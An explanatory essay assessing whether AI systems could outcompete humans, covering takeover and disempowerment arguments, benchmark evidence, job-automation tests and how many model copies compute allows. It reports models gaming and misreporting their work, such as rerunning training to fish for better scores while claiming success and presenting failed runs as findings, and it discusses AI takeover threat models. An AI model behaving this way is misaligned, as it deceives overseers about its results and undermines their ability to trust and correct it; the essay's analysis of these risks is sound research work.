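# Whether AI Systems Would Outcompete Humans for Resources and Survival

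## What it means for AI to compete with humans for survival

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks that once required human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing software. They already outperform people on many of these tasks. Asking whether they would also outcompete people means asking whether they would end up holding the resources humans need to live, and whether humans would survive the loss. Resources here are lasting things that parties can trade or fight over, such as energy, land, materials, computer chips and money.

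*Capability* means how well a system can perform a stated task under stated conditions. *Competitive advantage* means whatever lets one party gain resources, or persist, at another's expense in a particular setting. A chess program is extremely capable at chess but has no advantage over its owner in anything else, because the owner can turn it off. Most of the dispute is about how capability turns into advantage, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of competition.

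### Four settings

The mildest competition takes place in markets, where buyers choose between sellers, employers choose between workers, and nobody takes anything by force. Translators, for example, compete this way with translation software. The winner gains a larger share of sales, wages or profits. The loser keeps what it already owned and may even grow richer in absolute terms if the winner's goods are cheap enough. But losing can be deadly for someone who owns nothing and can no longer earn enough to buy food.

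Parties can also compete without dealing with each other, by drawing on the same limited resource. Two species of tree in the same wood compete for light in this way. A town and a data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI) can likewise compete for a river's water or a power station's electricity. One party wins if it keeps growing while the other shrinks for lack of the resource, and this requires no hostility.

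In a contest between strategic opponents, each side considers the other's moves when choosing its own. Examples include chess, lawsuits, salary negotiations and hostile takeover bids. Rules or customs fix the stakes, so the winner takes the prize that was being contested. The loser can usually learn from the defeat and compete again.

In open conflict, the rules no longer apply. Each side may seize or destroy what the other has, including its people and machines, and a side wins once its opponent can no longer resist. Death can be the purpose of open conflict, whereas in a market or a shared habitat it would be a side effect.

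How well an AI competes in one setting is weak evidence of how well it would compete in another. A chess program that beats every grandmaster wins under fixed rules, with people supplying its electricity, so its victories are weak evidence about how AI would do in a war. But gains in one setting can help in another, because market profits can buy land and chips, which matter in a war.

### What losing would mean

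*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical study by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI, distinguishes four bad outcomes. Extinction ends human life. Near-extinction drastically reduces the population over thousands of years. Under loss of autonomy, people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Under loss of control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The paper counts only loss of control, the mildest of the four, as survival.

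The more common word for losing such a competition is *disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the future, with or without loss of life. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe as a separate premise, and does not assume that humans should always keep power. Carlsmith worries about runaway systems disempowering people, rather than people choosing to hand over power.

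Relative decline is milder still. Suppose humans own 90% of an economy of 100 units, and some decades later own 10% of an economy of 2,000. Their share has collapsed, but their holdings have more than doubled, from 90 units to 200. The decline matters only if their smaller share no longer keeps them safe from whoever owns the rest.

Humans could also lose quickly or gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. The accumulative kind could happen even if no AI system took over.

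Human extinction is probably the outcome that would require the most from AI systems. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, remarks that AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to cause full extinction. Self-sufficient AI would have the chips, power and robots to keep running and multiplying if every human died. A system without these that killed its maintenance staff would stop running soon afterward, but that would not deter a system indifferent to its own survival.

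### AI as a tool and AI as a party

When a company replaces its call-centre staff with software, the shareholders gain at the staff's expense, and the software gains nothing. Cases like this are contests among humans using better tools, and they can end with a few people holding nearly everything. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain and keep power for their own purposes, is a separate matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover and power-concentrating mechanisms as different challenges.

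Carlsmith's report describes the kind of system that could compete with humans. It outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world represents the effects of gaining power over humans with reasonable accuracy. AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with tools and little supervision, partly have the ability to plan and act on objectives. An agent becomes a rival when the objectives behind its plans differ from its owner's.

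In practice, it may be hard to distinguish AI systems competing with humans from humans using AI to compete with each other. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an effective AI worker needs the goal of making its company succeed, and that companies are already in conflict with one another, often with no gains to share. On their view, building good AI employees means building systems that reliably promote some people's welfare over other people's. This argument gives a reason to expect AI systems to conflict with humans, but only on behalf of other humans.

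### From Butler to Warwick

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became a well-known novelist. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machines. He argued that simple levers had developed into steamship engines and bulky clocks had shrunk into watches, and that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. Because machines were also improving far faster than living things, he concluded that people were creating their own successors.

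Butler expected machines to domesticate humans, not slaughter them. Humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and the machines would treat them kindly because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and, above all, help them reproduce. If mankind died out, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse". This dependence would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which Butler thought a very remote prospect. Butler nonetheless ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if such a war is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. In its introduction to a 1935 reprint, The Press described the letter as the first appearance of ideas that Butler developed more fully in the novel *Erewhon*.

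A century after the letter, the statistician I. J. Good drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, a definition that reached later readers through *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, which Good did not show.

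Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, gave the argument its most confident form in the book *March of the Machines* (1997). In *Come in humans, your time is up*, a newspaper summary published the day after the book, Warwick (1997) argued that human dominance must rest on intelligence, since many animals are stronger and faster than humans, and that machines will surpass human intelligence. Warwick thought intelligent networks with no physical means of acting could only take over banking, the stock exchange and trade, while networks with a military presence could turn war into a chess game with humans as the pawns. Warwick answered the objection that people can always switch a machine off by saying that a country which switched off its own military machines would be vulnerable to its enemy's.

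Warwick later gave a shorter version of this argument in an interview with Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*. He said that humans are dominant because they have intelligence and also "the power to do something about it", so anything that exceeded them in both would probably end up in charge. He then claimed that the outcome depends entirely on whether machines can be more intelligent than humans, which leaves out his own condition about power.

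Later writers have tried to fill that gap. Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species suggestive but "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Humans can also steer much of how AI develops, whereas chimpanzees had no influence on how humans evolved.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case that AI would outcompete humans needs something like the following.

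1. AI systems are better than people at many tasks.
2. The lead becomes general, so that AI systems surpass the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks.
3. The lead turns into resources.
4. AI systems can sustain themselves without human labour.
5. AI systems want what humans need, or use it up in pursuit of something else.
6. Humans cannot prevent it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Machines might pass every exam and still have no access to mines and power stations, or they might run the mines and willingly send the ore where people ask. Butler accepted that machines would eventually be supreme but denied that they could yet do without people. Good's proviso about docility concerns only the last two premises.

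All six premises must be true together, so the probability that they all hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. If each premise is 80% likely, the product is about 26%. At 60% each, it is below 5%. Carlsmith used the same method with a different list of six premises, covering the feasibility of powerful planning systems, the incentives to build them, the difficulty of making them safe, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe. In 2021, this gave roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. The structure of the argument is more trustworthy than the estimate, which Carlsmith describes as "highly-unstable".

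Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Destruction requires all four protections to fail, so here optimists have to argue that at least one will hold. The calculation multiplies probabilities, as Carlsmith's does, so four protections that each had an independent, even chance of failing would leave a risk of one in sixteen. But a race between companies could undermine a ban and weaken oversight at the same time, and the risk would then be higher.

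Humans could still be in danger even if some of the six premises were false. Cappelen and colleagues report an objection to the second premise, that intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case superiority at many separate tasks may never add up to general superiority. They answer that millions of AI systems at roughly human level would be dangerous without any superintelligence if they controlled large parts of the economy and weapons. The fourth premise matters greatly for extinction but much less for disempowerment, since a ruler can depend on its subjects' labour.

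Capability alone cannot establish the fifth premise, because how well a system can do something doesn't show whether it will. The usual argument for closing this gap is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal and that intelligent agents with very different goals will therefore tend to seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. The claim that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter too, including fairness and the welfare of others.

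Thorstad also tried a standard example on GPT-4o, by then an old model, asking whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand instructions better than the older thought experiments assumed, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task when nobody has asked it the moral question.

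Cappelen and colleagues agree that humans could survive even if AI systems were indifferent to them rather than benevolent. A system absorbed in obscure mathematics, or one that left for space, would have no reason to harm anyone. But they doubt that indifference would last, because computing consumes physical resources that people also want, and even an indifferent system may resist human attempts to control it. If such systems left, developers would build new ones that they could exploit. This pressure is part of the wider question of selection among AI systems.

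The premise has two halves because AI systems would need some reason to act against people in open conflict, but in competition for a shared resource they could harm people just by using enough of it. People who drain a marsh for housing harm the frogs there without disliking them. Thorstad's point applies here too, because an agent that gave real weight to human welfare would take such side effects into account. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight future systems will give human welfare when that means sacrificing other goals, and we can't determine that by measuring their skill.

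A preventive ban would have to hold against every government and company with an interest in breaking it. Replying to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could plausibly deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. The doubt is reasonable, but it assumes that such systems already exist, and people have far more room to act before they do.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

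"Better than humans" is a poor description of AI progress because it hides how much AI systems still depend on people. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes asking what would happen to the output of a whole sector of the economy if the people disappeared, or if the AI systems did.

*Adequacy* is the point at which machines can produce something, however little, with no people involved. *Parity* is the point at which losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. *Supremacy* is the point at which output would rise if the people left. If Y is output with both, M is output with machines alone, and H is output with people alone, then adequacy means M > 0, parity means M > H, and supremacy means M > Y.

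Machines can be very useful without being able to work independently, as farming shows. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% if people had to farm like medieval peasants, without tractors or other machines. If all the people stopped work, the combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to more than 190% because people and machines each multiply what the other can do, so both can be close to indispensable. By this measure, farm machinery has not reached even adequacy, although it is immensely productive. According to Cotra, the same has been true of every major sector throughout history.

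In chess, by contrast, a team of a human and a computer can draw against a computer if the human defers to the machine on every move, but the human is then "pure deadweight". Anyone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would leave people out.

The two sectors that matter most in this scheme are AI research and AI production, which covers everything physical that goes into making and running the systems, from chip factories to power plants. In the same post, Cotra judged that AI research was probably just short of adequacy, because teams of agents left entirely alone would likely get stuck within weeks, but would not have been very surprised to learn that it had already passed the threshold. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, as millions of AI systems doing research sped up the work. Production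 would follow once AI systems had learned to operate robots and run mines from far less data than they need today, and once enough of the machinery existed.

The weakest step in that forecast is probably the last, from research to mines and factories, because chess and software offer little precedent for it. The thresholds also don't determine who owns the output or what the machines are for. For example, a fully automated farm could feed its owners, everyone, or nobody. Cotra writes that at supremacy in AI production, every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world "if they wanted to".

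## Tasks on which AI systems outperform people, and tasks on which they do not

The first of the six premises, that AI systems are better than people at many tasks, is the least disputed. Which tasks, and how much better, are harder to establish because every figure depends on which people took part and what the rules let them do.

### How a comparison with people works

Researchers usually measure AI systems with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Comparing them with people also requires a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that benchmark designers often aim only to tell new models from old ones, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model outperforms people.

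Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis shows how much the rules of a comparison between AI and people matter. In 2025, the company tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, MAI-DxO imitates a panel of physicians with different approaches, and the test measured both diagnostic accuracy and the resources used. The system diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for a group of 21 American and British doctors. But all the doctors were generalists, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that they were not allowed to use search engines, textbooks or AI, or to consult colleagues or specialists. A doctor facing a difficult case would normally turn to at least one of these.

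MAI-DxO scored more than four times as high as doctors, but the doctors were working without their usual help, and the result doesn't show how much of the lead would remain if they had it. The cases also came from write-ups in a journal, so neither the system nor the doctors had to notice that a patient was limping or leaving something out.

The choice of people to compare AI with matters just as much in other fields. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, a single-player strategy video game, at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models could hardly win. At the hardest difficulty, however, the best model won 20% of its games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

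Researchers must also decide whether to count a system's best attempt or its typical one. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The 99% figure is a fair measure of ability if someone can recognise the right answer, as with a password or a mathematical proof. Otherwise, the user has to pick one of the 500 answers at random, with a 1% chance of being right.

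Equipment can also distort comparisons between models. The newsletter Latent Space reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and its chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The software company MindStudio considers the adapter fair if the finished product works the same way, but considers the comparison misleading. The team behind the benchmark has warned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

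Scores also usually leave out price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the cost of using Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. An AI system could therefore do better work than the available person and still be too expensive for the job.

### Mathematics and software

AI systems have their clearest lead in mathematics. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems.

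AI systems now solve problems that nobody had solved, as well as benchmark problems with known answers. One example is an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe the forces inside the atomic nucleus. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a computer-checked version of the proof in November 2026. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written version. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the same month that a new model had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had proved that theorem in the 1990s, so the model wrote out a known result in a form that a computer can check line by line.

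An open mathematical problem sets the most demanding human baseline, because every specialist who tried it has failed, despite being free to use any tools and often having decades to work on it. Solving one is therefore strong evidence of superhuman performance on that problem, but weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole, because successes attract far more attention than failed attempts.

Results on software are more mixed. Epoch scores models separately by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. On Terminal Bench 4.0, which tests long jobs that a model carries out by typing commands, Astra scored about 57.9% and Fable 5.1 about 55.8%, according to MindStudio. Kan and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks from 11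 fields in which they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Code written by AI systems can also pass automated tests without being good. The benchmark SWE-bench contains real problems from shared programming projects and uses automated tests to determine whether a model's change to the code works. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers of such projects, who decide which changes to accept, rejected half of the changes that had passed, citing poor code quality and broken conventions. Newer models may well do better, but a higher test score alone wouldn't show that, because the tests check only whether the code works.

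### How long a task an agent can finish

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 60% on an easy test may show less ability than 10% on a hard one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take human experts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, because the two hours refer to how long the task takes a human expert.

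METR's original study used 170 software tasks, which took people between two seconds and eight hours. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR hired people to do the tasks and paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which is less affected by one very slow worker than an ordinary average is. Twelve language models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit.

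METR next fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Real curves have different slopes, but the gap between "can do it half the time" and "can do it unsupervised" is always wide.

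The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. A revision of the method in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. Extrapolating from the February figure at these two rates gives horizons of between 29 and 51 hours for the best models of November 2026.

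AI systems' time horizons are getting harder to measure. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its enlarged collection has relatively few tasks that the newest models can't complete. When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. In early 2026, estimates based on a different benchmark, WeirdML, gave a similar doubling time but horizons almost four times as long.

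The human completion times that METR uses can bias the models' time horizons in either direction. METR counts only the people who succeeded, so a task that most experts fail can appear shorter than it is, which makes the horizons too short. But people who are new to a piece of software take longer than those who work on it every day, which makes the horizons longer than they would be if experienced employees had set the times.

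The biggest limitation is that these are software tasks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to work by looking at a screen and clicking. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. These shorter horizons were growing at about the same rate as the others, though, and models have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

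### Epoch's test on its own work

To find out what benchmarks miss, Ho gave AI agents three pieces of his own work in February 2026. He asked them to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write an article from supplied data, and move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. All three attempts failed. The rebuilt website worked, but its predictions were very different from the original model's. After about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started from scratch. In the publishing task, which takes a person about two hours, one agent copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes.

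Epoch turned this into a larger test in October. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders used a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

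The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier items on the list. An employee who submitted any of these outputs would have had it sent back. In one task, Astra designed a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

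Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two at the top of its overall index of AI capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

A model can do most of a job and still fail. Suppose an acceptable report has to satisfy ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It will satisfy all ten in about 1% of its reports. At 95% per requirement, the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, but this rough calculation suggests that models could improve for a long time with little apparent benefit, then become useful quite suddenly. Hong and colleagues similarly expect economic effects to grow as models pass the human standard on one task after another.

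Epoch's researchers have already dropped one task, basic charting, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes the remaining test harder, so AI systems can improve a good deal while the verdict remains "not yet". The test also covers only one small organisation, whose staff do research and writing and judge the results themselves. It is better evidence about whether AI can replace a researcher than about whether it can replace a bookkeeper.

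Other tests of whole jobs give similar results. The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour working days in which duties change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. An employee who completed only seven days in ten would probably lose the job. However, the scores vary so widely that most models' results are a poor guide to what the best one can do.

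Epoch has also tested models on AI research, the sector from which Cotra expects automation to spread to mines and factories. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. The target was a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to know about it. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gains, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of them.

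Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match its results, which suggests that carrying out an idea is as much of an obstacle as having one. The experiment tested only one technique, and stronger models than the two in the main test were available by the time Owen and Bye published.

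### Why checkable tasks fall first

AI tends to do best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A program that checks a proof or runs code can grade millions of attempts at low cost, far more than an experienced editor could read. Ho also points out that companies have more reason to work on coding than on writing, because the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers and only around 350,000 people in writing jobs, who earn roughly half as much.

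A checker remains useful after training. In the earlier example, 500 attempts with a 1% chance each are almost certain to include a correct answer, but this helps only if something can identify it. Mathematics benefits from this more than any other subject, though people still have to judge whether the statement the computer checked is the one that physicists or mathematicians care about.

Developers can replace the editor with another AI model that grades the attempts, but the trained model may then learn to produce whatever earns high grades. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Most of the user reactions Mowshowitz collected were negative. Reactions from a model's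 first weeks are weak evidence, but this is the failure one would expect from training against an imperfect grader.

Another, less interesting explanation is that people notice progress where they can measure it. Ho compares benchmark designers to someone searching under a streetlight, because they choose tidy tasks that a computer can grade quickly and often. GDPval, an expensive benchmark by OpenAI, tried to avoid this by using realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark was released, but Ho found that AI's economic effects were still muted in February 2026. This suggests that GDPval missed some of what those occupations involve, although companies also take time to change how they work.

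Neither explanation covers every case. Inventing footnotes was one of the worst failures in Ho's test, even though anyone can check a footnote against the original. Ho attributes this kind of failure to Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy.

AI systems are also improving at some kinds of judgement that no program can check. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research plans in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses in which AI is already better than human experts at judging which experiments are worth running. Judgement therefore seems to be developing late and unevenly in AI systems, and it would be rash to argue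 from it that human superiority will last.

### Learning on the job

A new employee who does badly in the first week usually improves within six months, but most of what a language model has learned is fixed when its training ends. During a job it can use the text in its context window and any notes it has saved, but the experience doesn't change the model. An agent that has worked on a company's accounts for months may have to rebuild its understanding of them from its files every morning.

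Epoch built a benchmark around this weakness, using the complex board game Earthborne Rangers to test whether models improve at a difficult task by attempting it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July reported results suggesting that they struggle to. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart was a related failure, because the model didn't pick up Epoch's style from examples that contained what it needed to know. The October scores may partly reflect this gap too, since the models had a new employee's information but were judged by the standard of established staff.

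Some indirect evidence, though, suggests that models can apply general skill to something fairly new, which would make learning on the job less important. Slay the Spire 2 came out in 2026, so models had read much less about it than about the original, yet Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest difficulty. Top human players win about 95%. The result doesn't show that Astra got better as it played.

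Developers can also partly make up for AI systems' weakness in memory and learning from experience. They release new models every few months and can train each one to avoid the mistakes of the last. This works well for problems that many users share, but much less well for learning the habits of one office. Both abilities were probably still weak in late 2026, though the most direct test of them was by then five months old and predated several generations of models.

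### How general the lead is

The second premise requires AI systems to surpass the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some evidence for it is that AI systems' abilities tend to rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, against a previous best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That was above the trend since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Epoch can put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, whereas a single score would be of little use for comparing models if each were good at a few unrelated things.

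The index compares models with one another, so a score of 174 can't be converted into a distance above or below human performance. It also combines benchmarks that overrepresent tasks that are easy to grade, so it has the same bias. If it measured everything an employer needs, the two top-ranked models should have come closer to passing Epoch's test.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, uses a less demanding definition of general ability, which requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and "jagged" means that the model is far ahead of people at some things and well behind them at others, often within the same task. Mollick finds that the gaps no longer consist of simple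 errors, which makes them harder to describe. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. It also compares AI with most experts, whereas the second premise compares it with the best.

As of December 2026, the second premise is false. The disagreement is about how long it will stay false. Those who expect AI to take a general lead soon can point out that gaps have been closing quickly. Models went from near-hopeless to near-perfect at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire in six months, and METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months or faster. Ho gave each of the three failed tasks no more than a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026, and expected the chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

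Ho also gives the best reason for caution, which is that automating one task makes another the bottleneck. Once AI could write good interview questions for Epoch's podcast, the hard part would be asking the right follow-up during the conversation. People often don't know that a skill is necessary until everything around it has been automated, so forecasts based on a list of known tasks tend to predict automation too early. Ho still expects AI to overcome the last bottleneck eventually.

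Whether an AI system outperforms people in general depends on its weakest important ability, which can lag long after its average performance is very high. That weakness limits an employer who wants to replace a worker, because a person must stay to correct the system's mistakes. The same weakness protects people less when the system is their rival. A system that designs cluttered charts and misreads its instructions could still defeat people in a contest that depended on mathematics or software.

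## Copying, speed and running cost

An AI model no more capable than a competent professional could still shift the balance between AI systems and people, because whoever has the model can run a million copies of it. Each human professional takes more than twenty years to raise and educate.

### Train once, run many times

Developers train a model once, over months and at great expense, to produce a file of numbers called the model's *weights*. Loading the file onto more chips creates another instance, which starts with everything the model learned in training. One loaded set of weights can also serve many sessions at once. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system runs 57.5 coding agents per chip with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

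Improvements to an AI system can be copied as easily as its skills. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company had thousands of agents working on famous mathematics problems in September 2026 when a further-trained version of their model became available. OpenAI moved the agents to the new version partway through the work. An employer would have to retrain human staff one by one to achieve the same result.

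### How many instances the power allows

Electricity sets a simple upper limit on the number of copies:

instances = available power ÷ power per instance

If each AI instance needed one kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run a million of them. A tenfold gain in efficiency would raise that to ten million, and a tenfold loss would cut it to 100,000. *Counting AGIs* does the same division with computing power instead of electricity.

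Measurements can now replace the invented kilowatt figure. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a hardware test that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a set speed. NVIDIA reports that its older H200 serves 2,600 agents per megawatt when running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its GB300 serves 61,400.

| Power per instance | Instances per gigawatt | Basis |
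| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kW | 100,000 | illustration |
| 1 kW | 1 million | illustration |
| 385 W | 2.6 million | H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 100 W | 10 million | illustration |
| 16 W | 61 million | GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

Changing the hardware therefore changed the estimate more than twentyfold. But the 16-watt figure is a favourable one, because it applies at the slowest of the test's three speeds, 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and faster agents take up more of a chip. NVIDIA's numbers imply that each GB300 chip drew about 940 watts, and a data centre needs further electricity for cooling. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also cheaper to run than the most capable models.

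Chips may be a tighter limit than power. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run. Running nonstop, agents using the best models would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees; the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. An agent would work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, so those hours would take roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would take about 31 gigawatts at NVIDIA's rate.

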